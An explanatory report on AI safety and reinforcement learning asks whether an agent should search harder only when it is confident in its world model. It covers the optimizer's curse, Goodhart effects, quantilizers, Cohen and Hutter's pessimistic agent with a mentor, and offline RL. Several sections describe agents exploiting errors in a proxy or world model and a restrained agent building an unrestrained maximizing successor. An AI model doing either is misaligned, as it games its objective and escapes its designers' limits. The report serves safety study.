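# Should an agent's optimization strength scale with its calibrated confidence in its world model?

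## What optimization strength and confidence in a world model mean

Many AI agents plan by predicting where various courses of action would lead, scoring the predictions, and carrying out the course with the best score. The predictions come from a world model, which is the agent's learned prediction of what follows from its actions, including the rewards if the agent has to learn those too. No learned model is right everywhere. An agent that compares millions of plans may well choose one that its model gets badly wrong, because an error in a plan's favour raises its score. An agent that compares only a handful will seldom come across such a plan. This raises the question, in AI safety and in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), of whether an agent should search harder when it has good grounds to trust its model and less hard when it doesn't.

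Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a simulated agent that must find its way through a door between two rooms. A world model called DINO-WM predicts where a sequence of actions will leave the agent, and a planner looks for the sequence whose predicted end comes closest to a picture of the goal. The planner draws 300 candidate sequences, keeps the best 30, draws 300 more that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After 11 rounds, its plan reached the goal in 56% of 148 test problems when executed. The success rate dropped to 39% after 30 rounds, although the predicted distance to the goal had kept falling, and to 28% with 60 rounds.

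Should this agent stop at 11 rounds because its model is unreliable, and go on to 30 or 3,000 when it has a better one? Could it tell which kind of model it had? In this report, "the coupling" means a rule or learned disposition that makes an agent search harder when it is more confident in its world model and less hard when it is less confident.

The designers want the agent to reach the goal, but the agent optimizes the predicted distance to the goal. This distance is a proxy, a measurable score that an agent optimizes in place of what its designers want. When developers train language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a second model that learns from human or AI judgements to score outputs.

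Measuring how far optimization has gone also requires a starting point. A policy is a way of choosing actions, and a reference policy is a trusted or ordinary policy that serves as this starting point, such as what people usually do, what a language model writes before anyone tunes it, or how a robot normally moves. *Back on Track* (2026) uses a planner that corrects a robot mid-task, drawing candidate actions from near the one the robot's usual policy would take. Implausible actions push the world model away from its training data and into errors that a search can exploit. Staying close to the usual action reduces this exploitation but does not eliminate it.

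### Confidence

An agent can be unsure of an outcome for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. For example, a robot may not know whether an unfamiliar door opens inwards, but a few tries would reduce its uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself, so a robot may know everything about dice and still be unable to predict the roll of a fair die, and more data will not help.

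Only epistemic uncertainty bears on whether an agent should trust its model. An agent with an excellent model of a roulette wheel is unsure about every spin, but that gives it no reason to doubt its calculation of the odds. If its optimization strength depended on total uncertainty, it would weaken its search needlessly in this case.

An agent's confidence is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. For example, about 80% of the claims to which it gives an 80% probability should be true. A common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent gives each of ten plans an 80% chance of reaching the goal. The squared gap is 0.04 (0.2 squared) for each success and 0.64 (0.8 squared) for each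 failure. If eight plans succeed, the agent was calibrated and its score is 0.16. If only five succeed, it was overconfident and its score is 0.34.

The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell good plans from bad ones. A planner needs both, because it can't choose between plans if it gives them all an 80% chance of success. An agent that gave 100% to the eight successes and 0% to the two failures would get a perfect score of 0, but it would be no better calibrated than the agent that gave 80% to all ten.

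Calibration also depends on which predictions are being assessed. If 80% of the ordinary plans that an agent gives an 80% chance of success do succeed, the same may not be true of plans chosen by a hard search, because the search selects plans partly for the errors in their ratings.

### Three measures of optimization strength

Optimization strength is how strongly an agent selects for a high score, compared with the reference policy. The simplest measure is bits of selection, which suits the quantilizer, an agent that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer as ranking the reference policy's actions by expected score and picking at random from the top fraction q, which limits the expected harm to 1/q times that of the reference policy. A quantilizer's strength in bits is log2(1/q), so choosing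 from the top half is one bit, the top tenth about 3.3, the top hundredth about 6.6, and the top millionth about 20.

KL divergence is a more general measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it for a policy π and a reference policy, one draws outputs from π, takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under π than under the reference, and averages the results. For a quantilizer this gives the same number as before, because every action that can still be chosen becomes exactly 1/q times as likely. But KL divergence counts any change from the reference, whether or not it improves the score. A policy that always does the same pointless thing can be very far from the reference without having optimized anything, so KL divergence measures optimization strength only where selection for the score caused the change.

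KL divergence from the reference model is the usual measure of optimization strength in best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model selects the best one. Many papers give this divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, with natural logarithms. For n = 100 that is about 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Even if selection always returns the better answer, the divergence is only one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when each answer is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat, which is normal for long texts but not for multiple-choice questions.

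The third measure is the planning horizon, how far ahead an agent looks. Planners often set it through a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The horizon is then roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed why looking further ahead amounts to searching harder. They counted the policies that could be best under some possible model of how the world moves from state to state. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), the policy that earns the largest immediate reward. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and it includes almost every policy when γ is close to 1. With a long horizon, the agent therefore chooses among many more policies whose value could be misestimated because of errors in the model.

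Jiang and colleagues then generated 1,000 small random worlds, estimated a model of each from limited data, and planned with different horizons. The true objective always had γ = 0.99. On average, planning with a clearly smaller γ gave the best results, and the best γ rose with the amount of data. This is a small example of optimization strength scaling with confidence, using the amount of data as a proxy for confidence.

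But a short horizon can also cause failures. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a robot planner a perfect simulator in place of a learned model and had it plan five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of cases when the target was five steps away and in 41% when it was twenty steps away. Model error did not cause that drop. A planner has trouble telling good actions from poor ones when its goal lies beyond its horizon, so shortening the horizon of an agent with a doubtful model may replace failures caused by model error with failures caused by the short horizon.

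### Why hard search disappoints

Suppose an agent compares n options that are all worth the same, and its estimates are right on average but have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is worth no more than the others, so it ranks first only because of error. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the average amount by which that estimate exceeds the option's true value as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

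| Options compared | KL divergence from a random pick, in bits | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 | 4.9 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. It can appear even when every individual estimate is unbiased, because choosing the option with the highest estimate creates the bias. The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) recomputed the case of three options in a correction to that paper. The average disappointment is 0.85 when all three have the same true value, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two standard deviations apart.

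The curse alone is a weak argument for searching less. If true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1, half of any estimate's lead over the average is real, on average. The best-looking of 100 options will seem about 3.5 better than average and be about 1.8 better, while the best-looking of 1,000 will seem about 4.6 better and be about 2.3 better. In this case, searching more options increases the disappointment but still leads to a better choice. An agent that knew these proportions could halve each estimate's distance from the average and expect no disappointment, and it would still choose the same option.

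*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this mild case regressional Goodhart. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The paper gives the example of a basketball team picked by height alone, whose players will be good, but not as good as their height suggests.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the agent out of the range in which the proxy and the goal are correlated. Weak search may not reveal the problem, so stronger search can run into it with little warning. The damage depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the true value plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the damage stays slight. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme true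 values, then among the top-scoring options, higher scores tend to go with lower true values.

The agent at the door looks like an extremal case. The model became less reliable as the search went on. When Tian and colleagues executed a sample of the agent's candidate plans, about 85% of a predicted difference between two plans carried over into reality at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. They traced the cause to mislabelled training data, which had taught the model to underestimate by half how far an action moves the agent, so the search had settled on actions that were too large. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a stranger error in a robot arm's world model, which predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed it. More search cannot fix an error like this, but better data may. Retraining the model on the planner's own failures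 raised success on the harder version of the task from 83.4% to 88.6%.

It is less clear how common such failures are. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved in some earlier round, and the other six failed 8% or less.

Demski and Garrabrant consider the reply that an agent should just use Bayes, correcting each estimate using its prior knowledge of likely values and errors. In principle, this also handles the extremal case. But it requires a set of hypotheses that includes something close to the truth, and a search for plans rated highly under those hypotheses will tend to find where the hypotheses are inaccurate. Demski and Garrabrant also list two other kinds of failure. In causal Goodhart, raising the proxy does nothing for the goal because the two only shared a cause. In adversarial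 Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies both ideas to reward models.

### Weak search, mild action and deferral

People who want an uncertain agent to "hold back" may mean that it should search less hard, do something milder, or leave the decision to someone else. An agent can do one of these without the others. A chess program searches very hard, but its actions are mild because it only moves pieces. A quantilizer whose reference policy is a surgeon's ordinary decisions searches weakly and will still sometimes amputate a leg. MIRI's announcement also treats low impact as an additional property that a designer specifies for a chosen domain.

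Weaker search and milder action each helped the agent at the door. Stopping the search after 11 rounds instead of the full 30 raised its success rate from 39% to 56%. Tian and colleagues also ran all 30 rounds but forbade any action larger than those in the training data. This made the actions milder without weakening the search, and the success rate was 52%. On another task, in which a robot arm moves a cube, the same limit on actions did not help, and success went from 64% to 61%. The bad plans there consisted mostly of actions of ordinary size in combinations that the model mispredicted.

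Deferral hands the choice to another party, as when a robot stops at the door and asks its operator. It is separate from how hard the agent searches beforehand. An agent might search a million plans and submit the one it ranks highest for approval, and the operator then has to judge a plan that a strong search selected for looking good. An agent that never defers might consider only three plans. Low confidence could reasonably trigger any of these responses, but only a change in how hard the agent searches couples optimization strength to confidence.

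### Five views

Supporters of tying optimization strength to confidence hold that an agent should search only as hard as its model's known reliability justifies. Supporters of pessimism would let the agent search at any strength, provided it values an option below its expected worth when the model is uncertain about it. Defenders of plain expected value answer that good probabilities already contain the uncertainty, so further caution counts it twice. Others distrust an agent's reports of its own confidence and would base the limit on tested results. Still others want limits that hold however confident the agent is, because a badly mistaken agent may be very confident.

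## The view that an agent should search only as hard as its model is known to be reliable

An agent that searches only as hard as its model's reliability justifies needs a measure of that reliability and a formula that converts it into a limit on search. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer provides the formula, but the designer has to measure the reliability. Later proposals are meant to derive the limit from what the agent knows about its own errors.

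### The quantilizer's bound

Suppose the reference policy picks action a with probability p(a), and let c(a) be the harm from that action that the proxy overlooks. This cost can be zero but never negative. The actions in a quantilizer's top fraction have a combined probability of q under the reference policy, and scaling this up to 1 makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives:

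expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the reference policy

The proof's only assumption about costs is that they are never negative, so the bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action, with a cost of 1,000, one time in a thousand, and every other action is harmless. The reference policy's expected cost is 1. If the disastrous action has the highest proxy score, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks it a tenth of the time, for an expected cost of 100, while a maximizer picks it every time, for a cost of 1,000.

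MIRI gives the example of an AI system tasked with curing cancer. It could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal disease more common, and that plan might score highly under a carelessly written objective. People almost never do this, so a quantilizer with a human reference policy is unlikely to do it either. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even for someone who can't recognize rot.

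No policy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. A bound that holds for every possible cost function must hold when a single action carries all the cost, so the policy can't give any action a a probability above p(a)/q. To maximize expected score under that cap, an agent gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is quantilizing.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can win only if it appears among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most n times the probability that the language model gives it in a single sample. The expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the unaided language model, however flawed the reward model that picks the winner.

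Demski and Garrabrant use the bound to set q. If the reference policy's expected cost is c and the designer will tolerate an expected cost of r, then c/q must not exceed r, so the smallest allowed q is c/r. With c = 1 and r = 50, the agent may choose from the top 2%, which is 5.6 bits of selection. If the designer finds a reference policy or a proxy with half the overlooked cost, q can fall to 1% and the agent gets one more bit. This is the simplest form of the coupling between search strength and reliability, but it is demanding, because 20 bits of search would require a reference policy whose expected cost is about a millionth of what the designer can tolerate.

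### Deriving q from errors in the proxy

The designer still has to choose the tolerated cost r, but Taylor found a way to do without it. Suppose we know only that the proxy misses the true value by at most k on average over the reference policy's actions. The agent chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed true value, assuming that the errors fall wherever they would hurt it most. It may also do nothing, which is worth zero. Taylor proved that if the agent acts at all, the best policy is a quantilizer. Its guaranteed value is the average proxy score of the top fraction q of the reference policy's actions, minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the average score and the possible overestimate, k/q, and the best q maximizes the difference between them.

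Suppose, for example, that the proxy scores of the reference policy's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The actions in the top fraction q then have an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed value, 1 − q/2 − k/q, is highest at q = √(2k).

| Average error of the proxy (k) | Best q | Bits of selection | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
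| 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.99 |

With an average error above 0.5, the agent can't guarantee anything better than zero, so it does nothing. Below that, it searches harder as the proxy gets more accurate, but each extra bit of search strength requires the average error to fall to a quarter of its previous value. Under a fixed tolerated cost, halving the error was enough.

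Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, extended this to agents whose beliefs include their own uncertainty. For each policy, Gillen's agent has a probability distribution over the policy's true value, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a generalization bound, a guarantee about how well these beliefs do on cases outside the training data. Gillen assumes that the beliefs' log loss, averaged over the reference policy's ordinary behaviour, is at most some number B. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the beliefs give to the truth, so it is high when the agent thought the truth unlikely. Designers can get B by testing the beliefs on held-out examples and adding a statistical margin.

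Gillen then treats the loss as the cost in the quantilizer's bound. A constant C keeps it from going negative:

average loss over the policies the agent might choose + C ≤ (B + C)/q

In Gillen's version, q can describe any policy that reweights the reference policy, provided it raises no option's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case result across all assignments of true values that satisfy the inequality. Concentrating on a few high-scoring options raises the expected score but lowers q, which loosens the inequality and admits worse assignments. The agent stops concentrating further when the extra risk outweighs the extra score.

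Gillen solved this max-min problem numerically for a toy world with 40 policies. The beliefs and the bound were both artificial. Gillen set the bound at more than ten times the actual expected loss because provable guarantees for neural networks tend to be loose. As the agent's information about the proxy improves, the best q falls from 0.63 to 0.36, then to 0.1 and 0.02, which raises selection from 0.7 to 5.6 bits. The 40 policies have an average reference probability of 2.5%, so a q of 0.02 leaves little room for randomness. The example confirms that the mathematics behaves as intended, but a real agent's beliefs and bound would have to come from data.

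The result depends on how the guarantee measures error, and is not always a quantilizer. If the guarantee limits the average distance between proxy and truth, as Taylor's does, an error of a given size counts the same wherever it occurs. Gillen's uses log loss, which also depends on how sure the agent was. Suppose two policies both have an expected value of 0.9, one based on long experience and the other on a rough guess. If the true value of each is 0.4, the first error adds a lot to the loss and the second adds little, so the worst case can include a large shortfall on the guess and still stay within the bound. Gillen's agent therefore sometimes skips the highest-ranked policies when their estimates are too noisy, whereas a quantilizer would give them as much weight as any other policy above the cutoff.

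Gillen hopes that this would let people give an agent a narrow task, such as running an experiment, without first writing down everything they value. They would rate some examples of the task done well and badly, and the agent would avoid outcomes far from those examples because their value is uncertain. Gillen expects learning when to be uncertain to be much easier than learning what people value in every situation, since a rule as simple as "less sure the further from the training data" might be enough. That is a conjecture about how learning generalizes, and the toy example doesn't test it.

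Gillen's team acknowledged in its *AISC team report* (2023) that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective has no reason to limit how hard it searches, because maximizing expected value is then the right procedure. The derivation assumes less knowledge, since its guarantee covers only the reference policy's ordinary behaviour, and hard search goes outside that range.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible model

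Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that searches every possible policy but judges each one by the least favourable world model it still considers plausible. The agent starts with a large set of world models and a probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it observes the world. At each step it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

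Suppose β is 95% and the agent has four world models and two plans.

| World model | Probability at first | Probability later | Value of the new plan | Value of the familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 8% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 7% | 1.5% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | 3% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.5 |

At first the agent needs to include models A, B and C to reach a combined probability above 95%. The new plan is worth only 0.1 under model C, so the agent takes the familiar one. Later, perhaps after the agent has watched someone else try the new plan, A and B are enough. The new plan is worth 0.9 under both, and this agreement makes the agent less cautious, so it takes the plan even though β has not changed.

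Cohen and Hutter prove that this happens in general. If the true model is among the candidates from the start, then as experience accumulates, the models in the top share β all come to predict what the agent will actually observe. They may still disagree about actions that nobody takes, so the agent can become confident about familiar actions while remaining as cautious as before about the rest.

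An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a human or a policy already considered safe. At every step, the agent randomly samples one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the modeled mentor would earn in that world. The agent defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. For example, if the margin is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 2, an agent that calculates 0.9 for the mentor and 0.5 for its own worst case defers 20% of the time.

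In the long run, the agent's policy gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

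Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is that an agent with β close enough to 1 will probably never be the one to cause, for the first time, any given event that a program of limited complexity could recognize. Nobody has to describe such an event to the agent in advance, or even think of it.

The proof pairs the true world model with an imaginary twin. The twin makes identical predictions until the event happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever. No observation made before the event can tell the two apart, so the twin's probability always stays at the same fraction of the true model's, which Cohen and Hutter call c_E. The true model's probability is unlikely to fall very far, because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. If β is high enough, the top share of models therefore always includes the twin, and any plan that causes the event at once has a worst-case value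 of zero. The agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that this protection ever fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E × w)

where w is the true model's initial probability.

This bound can require an extremely high β. If the true model starts at 1% and the twin is a thousandth as probable, β must be 0.9999999 to keep the risk of failure to 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a while at the start, which would raise the true model's probability before the agent takes over. That helps with w but does not change c_E. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent that never causes an unprecedented disaster by itself will also never try an unprecedented cure unless the mentor tries it first.

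Cohen and Hutter suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a 99% pessimistic agent should act on a pattern in its observations if the evidence makes the pattern more than 99% likely to be real. They think, with some hesitation, that people very often miss patterns that meet this threshold, which would give a cautious agent many opportunities to outperform its mentor. This argument is informal, and their theorems don't establish how much, if at all, the agent would outperform its mentor in a complicated world.

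This agent is near the border between two of the five views. It adjusts how it values options according to its confidence, as supporters of pessimism recommend and as offline reinforcement learning does with recorded data. But its behaviour still shows a form of coupling between confidence and optimization strength. It keeps to precedent or asks for help when its models disagree, and selects more strongly for reward as they come to agree.

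### Errors that the guarantees miss

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of the reference policy's expected harm. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted reference policy would come from and how anyone would estimate that harm. Rare disasters make the estimate especially hard. A mishap with a one-in-a-million probability and a harm of ten million units adds 10 units to the average, but a thousand trial runs would almost certainly miss it. A designer might then wrongly conclude that the reference policy is nearly harmless and permit a hard search. If the reference policy is learned by imitating people, its imitation errors add to the problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a pessimistic imitator to address this.

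Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) offers a partial defence. A person who teaches an agent its objective may forget to penalize some failures, but is less likely to overlook mistakes that people often make themselves. Carey adds that no method could guarantee good performance without an assumption of this kind. The defence covers frequent mistakes better than rare ones.

The proxy can also be badly wrong about ordinary behaviour, and a low limit on search then offers no protection by itself. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example in which the reference policy earns a true reward of about 0.31, and one proxy overrates an output that the reference policy could easily produce. A search on a small budget then achieves a proxy reward of 0.870 but a true reward of only about 0.042. The quantilizer's formula covers this case, because a large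 average error calls for a q near 1, but only if somebody has measured the error.

MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. This may be common, since small everyday choices can have large effects later. The harms and benefits of ordinary behaviour would then both be huge and roughly cancel out. A quantilizer may keep most of the harms, multiplied by up to 1/q, while selecting actions by a proxy that ignores the benefits.

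Gillen regards unfamiliar situations as one of the most important open problems. The reference policy restricts the agent's actions but can't restrict what happens around it. If a situation had zero probability under the training distribution, an average over that distribution contains no information about it, and B could be tiny while the agent's beliefs there are worthless. Gillen answers that the agent must then rely on prior knowledge of how the new situation resembles old ones, but this gives up the guarantee in the situations where supporters of the coupling most want one.

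Cohen and Hutter's agent handles novelty better, but its theorems require the true world model to be in the agent's set of candidate models. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every computable world model, which makes this assumption easy to accept, but such an agent can't be built. A smaller set is more practical but may leave out the true model, in which case the surviving models can all make the same wrong prediction. The quantilizer has an advantage here because its bound doesn't require an accurate model of any single action.

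### Long plans and the cost of computing them

Most agents make many decisions, and the quantilizer's guarantee can weaken with each one. An agent that chooses from the better half of its options applies only one bit of optimization per decision, but over ten decisions it can make a particular sequence of actions 1,024 times as likely as the reference policy would. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where quantilizers behave badly.

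An agent can safely choose each action separately from the top fraction q if the harms of its actions simply add up, because the total harm then stays within 1/q times the reference policy's total. But sometimes the harm comes from the combination of actions. Taylor imagines a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. A computer elsewhere happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but together they could write dangerous software. Choosing whole plans from the top fraction q restores the guarantee. Gillen suggests that the agent could build such a plan one action at a time, conditioning each new action's probability on the earlier actions. To do this, it must know how the probabilities of whole plans break down into those of single steps, which is rarely simple outside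 toy problems.

Computation is another obstacle. The obvious way to quantilize is to draw many plans from the reference policy, score them all and pick at random from the best. For q = 1% a few hundred plans are enough, but for q = one in a million the agent would have to score millions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a much faster method for worlds with a finite number of states, with computing time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It concludes that quantilizing in such worlds is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the method relies on a version of the assumption that costs add up, so it doesn't help with the trading program.

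For larger problems, Benjamin Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization* proposes approximating a quantilizer by reinforcement learning, with an untuned language model as one possible reference policy. The agent would learn to imitate the reference policy's histories that score above some threshold. It may then also copy choices that succeeded only by chance. For example, it may learn to buy lottery tickets, because people who became rich are more likely than others to have bought a winning one. Kolb offers a partial correction and expects that more will be needed. A comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training quantilizers an open problem, although Gillen has proposed a training objective. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, likewise presents the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design that could be built.

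Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is practical only with a very simple set of world models, though they hope that approximations will keep its good properties. Their results about matching the mentor hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long that takes, so an agent could need its mentor's help for a century and still satisfy the theorem. A stronger guarantee may not exist for worlds in which a single mistake can be permanent.

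### Choosing the setting

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objects that nobody has a principled way to set either q or β. He imagines one world where the best q is about 0.45 and the true value collapses below 0.3, and another where every q above 0.2 gives much the same result and the agent can safely go as low as 0.05. The designer can't tell which world applies, because plotting true value against q would require the true objective, and the quantilizer was proposed because nobody can fully describe that objective. β is even harder to interpret. If an agent comes across an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, whether it should press the button depends on whether that would start a launch or cancel one, and no general level of caution gives the right answer in both cases.

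Gillen's derivation is the best available reply on how to set q, because it replaces a guess with a measurement of how well the agent's beliefs do on ordinary policies. It only guarantees a result in the worst case, so it doesn't find the best q in each of Armstrong's worlds and will be too cautious wherever the proxy is better than the guarantee. How much this matters depends on how loose the guarantee is. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a program that recognizes handwritten digits, when the true error is estimated at 1.8%. Under Taylor's formula for evenly spread scores, an overstatement of that size would make q about three times too large, and the agent would lose 1.6 bits of selection. With a fixed tolerated cost, it would lose 3.2 bits. Either loss is tolerable for an agent that starts with 20 bits but severe for one that starts with four.

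The reply is weaker for β. Cohen and Hutter's formula gives the β needed for a chosen level of risk, but it depends on the initial probabilities of the true model and its twin, which nobody knows.

Even a well-founded limit works only if the people using the agent keep it in place. Demski and Garrabrant describe the tolerated risk as a knob that appears to improve performance as one turns it up, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Gillen concedes that the derived limit would also restrict an agent's abilities in a way that tempts people to bypass it. A measured q may be somewhat easier to defend than an arbitrary one, but a company would still feel pressure to lower its q if a competitor ran the same model with a q a tenth as large.

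### Successors without the restraint

An agent that limits its own search may build another agent that doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or creates a successor. The problem is worse for agents that aim for a good enough score, because handing the task to a maximizer is a very effective way to reach that score.

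MIRI replies that a quantilizer would seldom hand its decisions to a maximizer if its reference policy seldom does. If people would do so once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1% would do so at most once in ten thousand. This bound works well for unusual acts, but engineers routinely write programs that optimize something. A quantilizer with an engineer's habits as its reference policy might build a strong optimizer without doing anything unusual.

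Another reply draws on Taylor's max-min problem. An agent that quantilizes because it wants the best guaranteed result can judge possible successors by the same standard. A maximizing successor would concentrate on whichever plan looks best, and the worst case for such a plan is very bad, so the agent has a reason to build a successor with the same restraint. This argument depends on the agent caring about the guaranteed result, so it doesn't apply to an agent that wants a high score and simply has a quantilizing step attached. Gillen did not count on stability, and suggested a separate penalty for policies that would gain much more power than people expect the quantilizer to have.

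Cohen and Hutter's agent has more protection here, at least in theory. Building an unrestrained successor for the first time is an unprecedented event, so if a program in the relevant complexity class could recognize it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave it to its mentor. By a corollary, the agent would probably also see no use in causing the event, because its worst-case value afterwards is zero. But once the mentor has built such a successor and no disaster has followed, the theorem no longer rules out the agent building another.

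## The view that uncertain outcomes should be valued at less than their expected worth

Cohen and Hutter's agent considers every possible policy and relies on pessimistic values to keep it from acting on a mistaken model. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning apply the same idea to recorded data. Their learner gets a fixed set of records, such as hospital files that list patients' conditions, treatments and outcomes, and has to find a better policy than the one that produced them, without trying anything out. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to medicine, education and recommendation systems, where experiments affect real people and accurate simulators are hard to build. The policy that produced the records is the natural reference policy, and the question is how far the learner should depart from it.

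### How untried actions come to look good

Most offline methods learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by γ. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate towards a target:

target = reward received + γ × Q(next state, the action the learner would take there)

The last term causes the trouble. As Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the target uses actions that the learner's own policy selects, but training only corrects Q on actions in the records. An action outside the records gets its value by extrapolation. Since the policy is trained to choose actions with high values, it tends to pick those that the extrapolation has overrated. An ordinary reinforcement learner would try such an action, get a lower reward than it predicted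 and reduce its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that reward.

The error also spreads to earlier steps. Suppose that in one spot, a robot's records contain only one action, standing still, which is worth 1. The network values jumping at 3, but it is really worth 0. The learner therefore plans to jump. With γ = 0.99 and no rewards along the way, the step leading to this spot gets a value of 2.97 instead of 0.99, and ten steps back the value is still 2.7 instead of 0.9. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general result that the overestimate at each step includes the discounted overestimate at the next. The optimizer's curse therefore applies again at every step of the calculation.

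### Subtracting the uncertainty

The pessimist's remedy is to replace each estimate with a lower one:

penalized value = estimate − weight × uncertainty

Jiang and Xie explain why this works using a single choice among several options. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 1,000 patients and 70% recovered, and gave treatment B to 10 patients and 90% recovered. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, the true recovery rate is within about 4 percentage points of the observed one for A and within 43 points for B, with 95% confidence in each case. The lower ends of these ranges are 66% for A and 47% for B, so a learner that compares them instead of the observed rates picks A rather than B.

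The guarantee holds if every option's true value lies inside its range. The learner picks the option whose range has the highest lower end, so its choice is worth at least the lower end of the best option's range. It can therefore lose at most the gap between the best option's true value and that lower end. This gap depends only on how well the records cover the best option, however uncertain the other options are. A learner that picks the highest estimate has no such guarantee, because one badly overrated option is enough to mislead it.

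For policies with many steps, the theory uses a coefficient C to measure how well the data cover a policy π. C is the largest ratio, across all combinations of state and action, of how often the combination occurs under π to how often it occurs in the data. If some combination makes up 20% of the policy's steps and 2% of the data, C is at least 10. If the policy does something the data never contain, C is infinite.

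In the bounds that Jiang and Xie give, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks with the number of records n as follows:

without pessimism: shortfall ∝ √(largest C of any policy the learner might choose / n)

with pessimism: shortfall ∝ √(C of the policy to be matched / n)

In a task with 20 steps and two choices at each, where every sequence of choices leads somewhere different, there are about a million sequences, and no dataset can cover all of them with a coefficient below a million. But if a tenth of the records follow the best sequence, its coefficient is at most 10. The pessimistic learner's bound then requires about a hundred-thousandth as much data as a bound that depends on covering every sequence. If the data leave out the best policy, the guarantee still applies to the best policy they cover.

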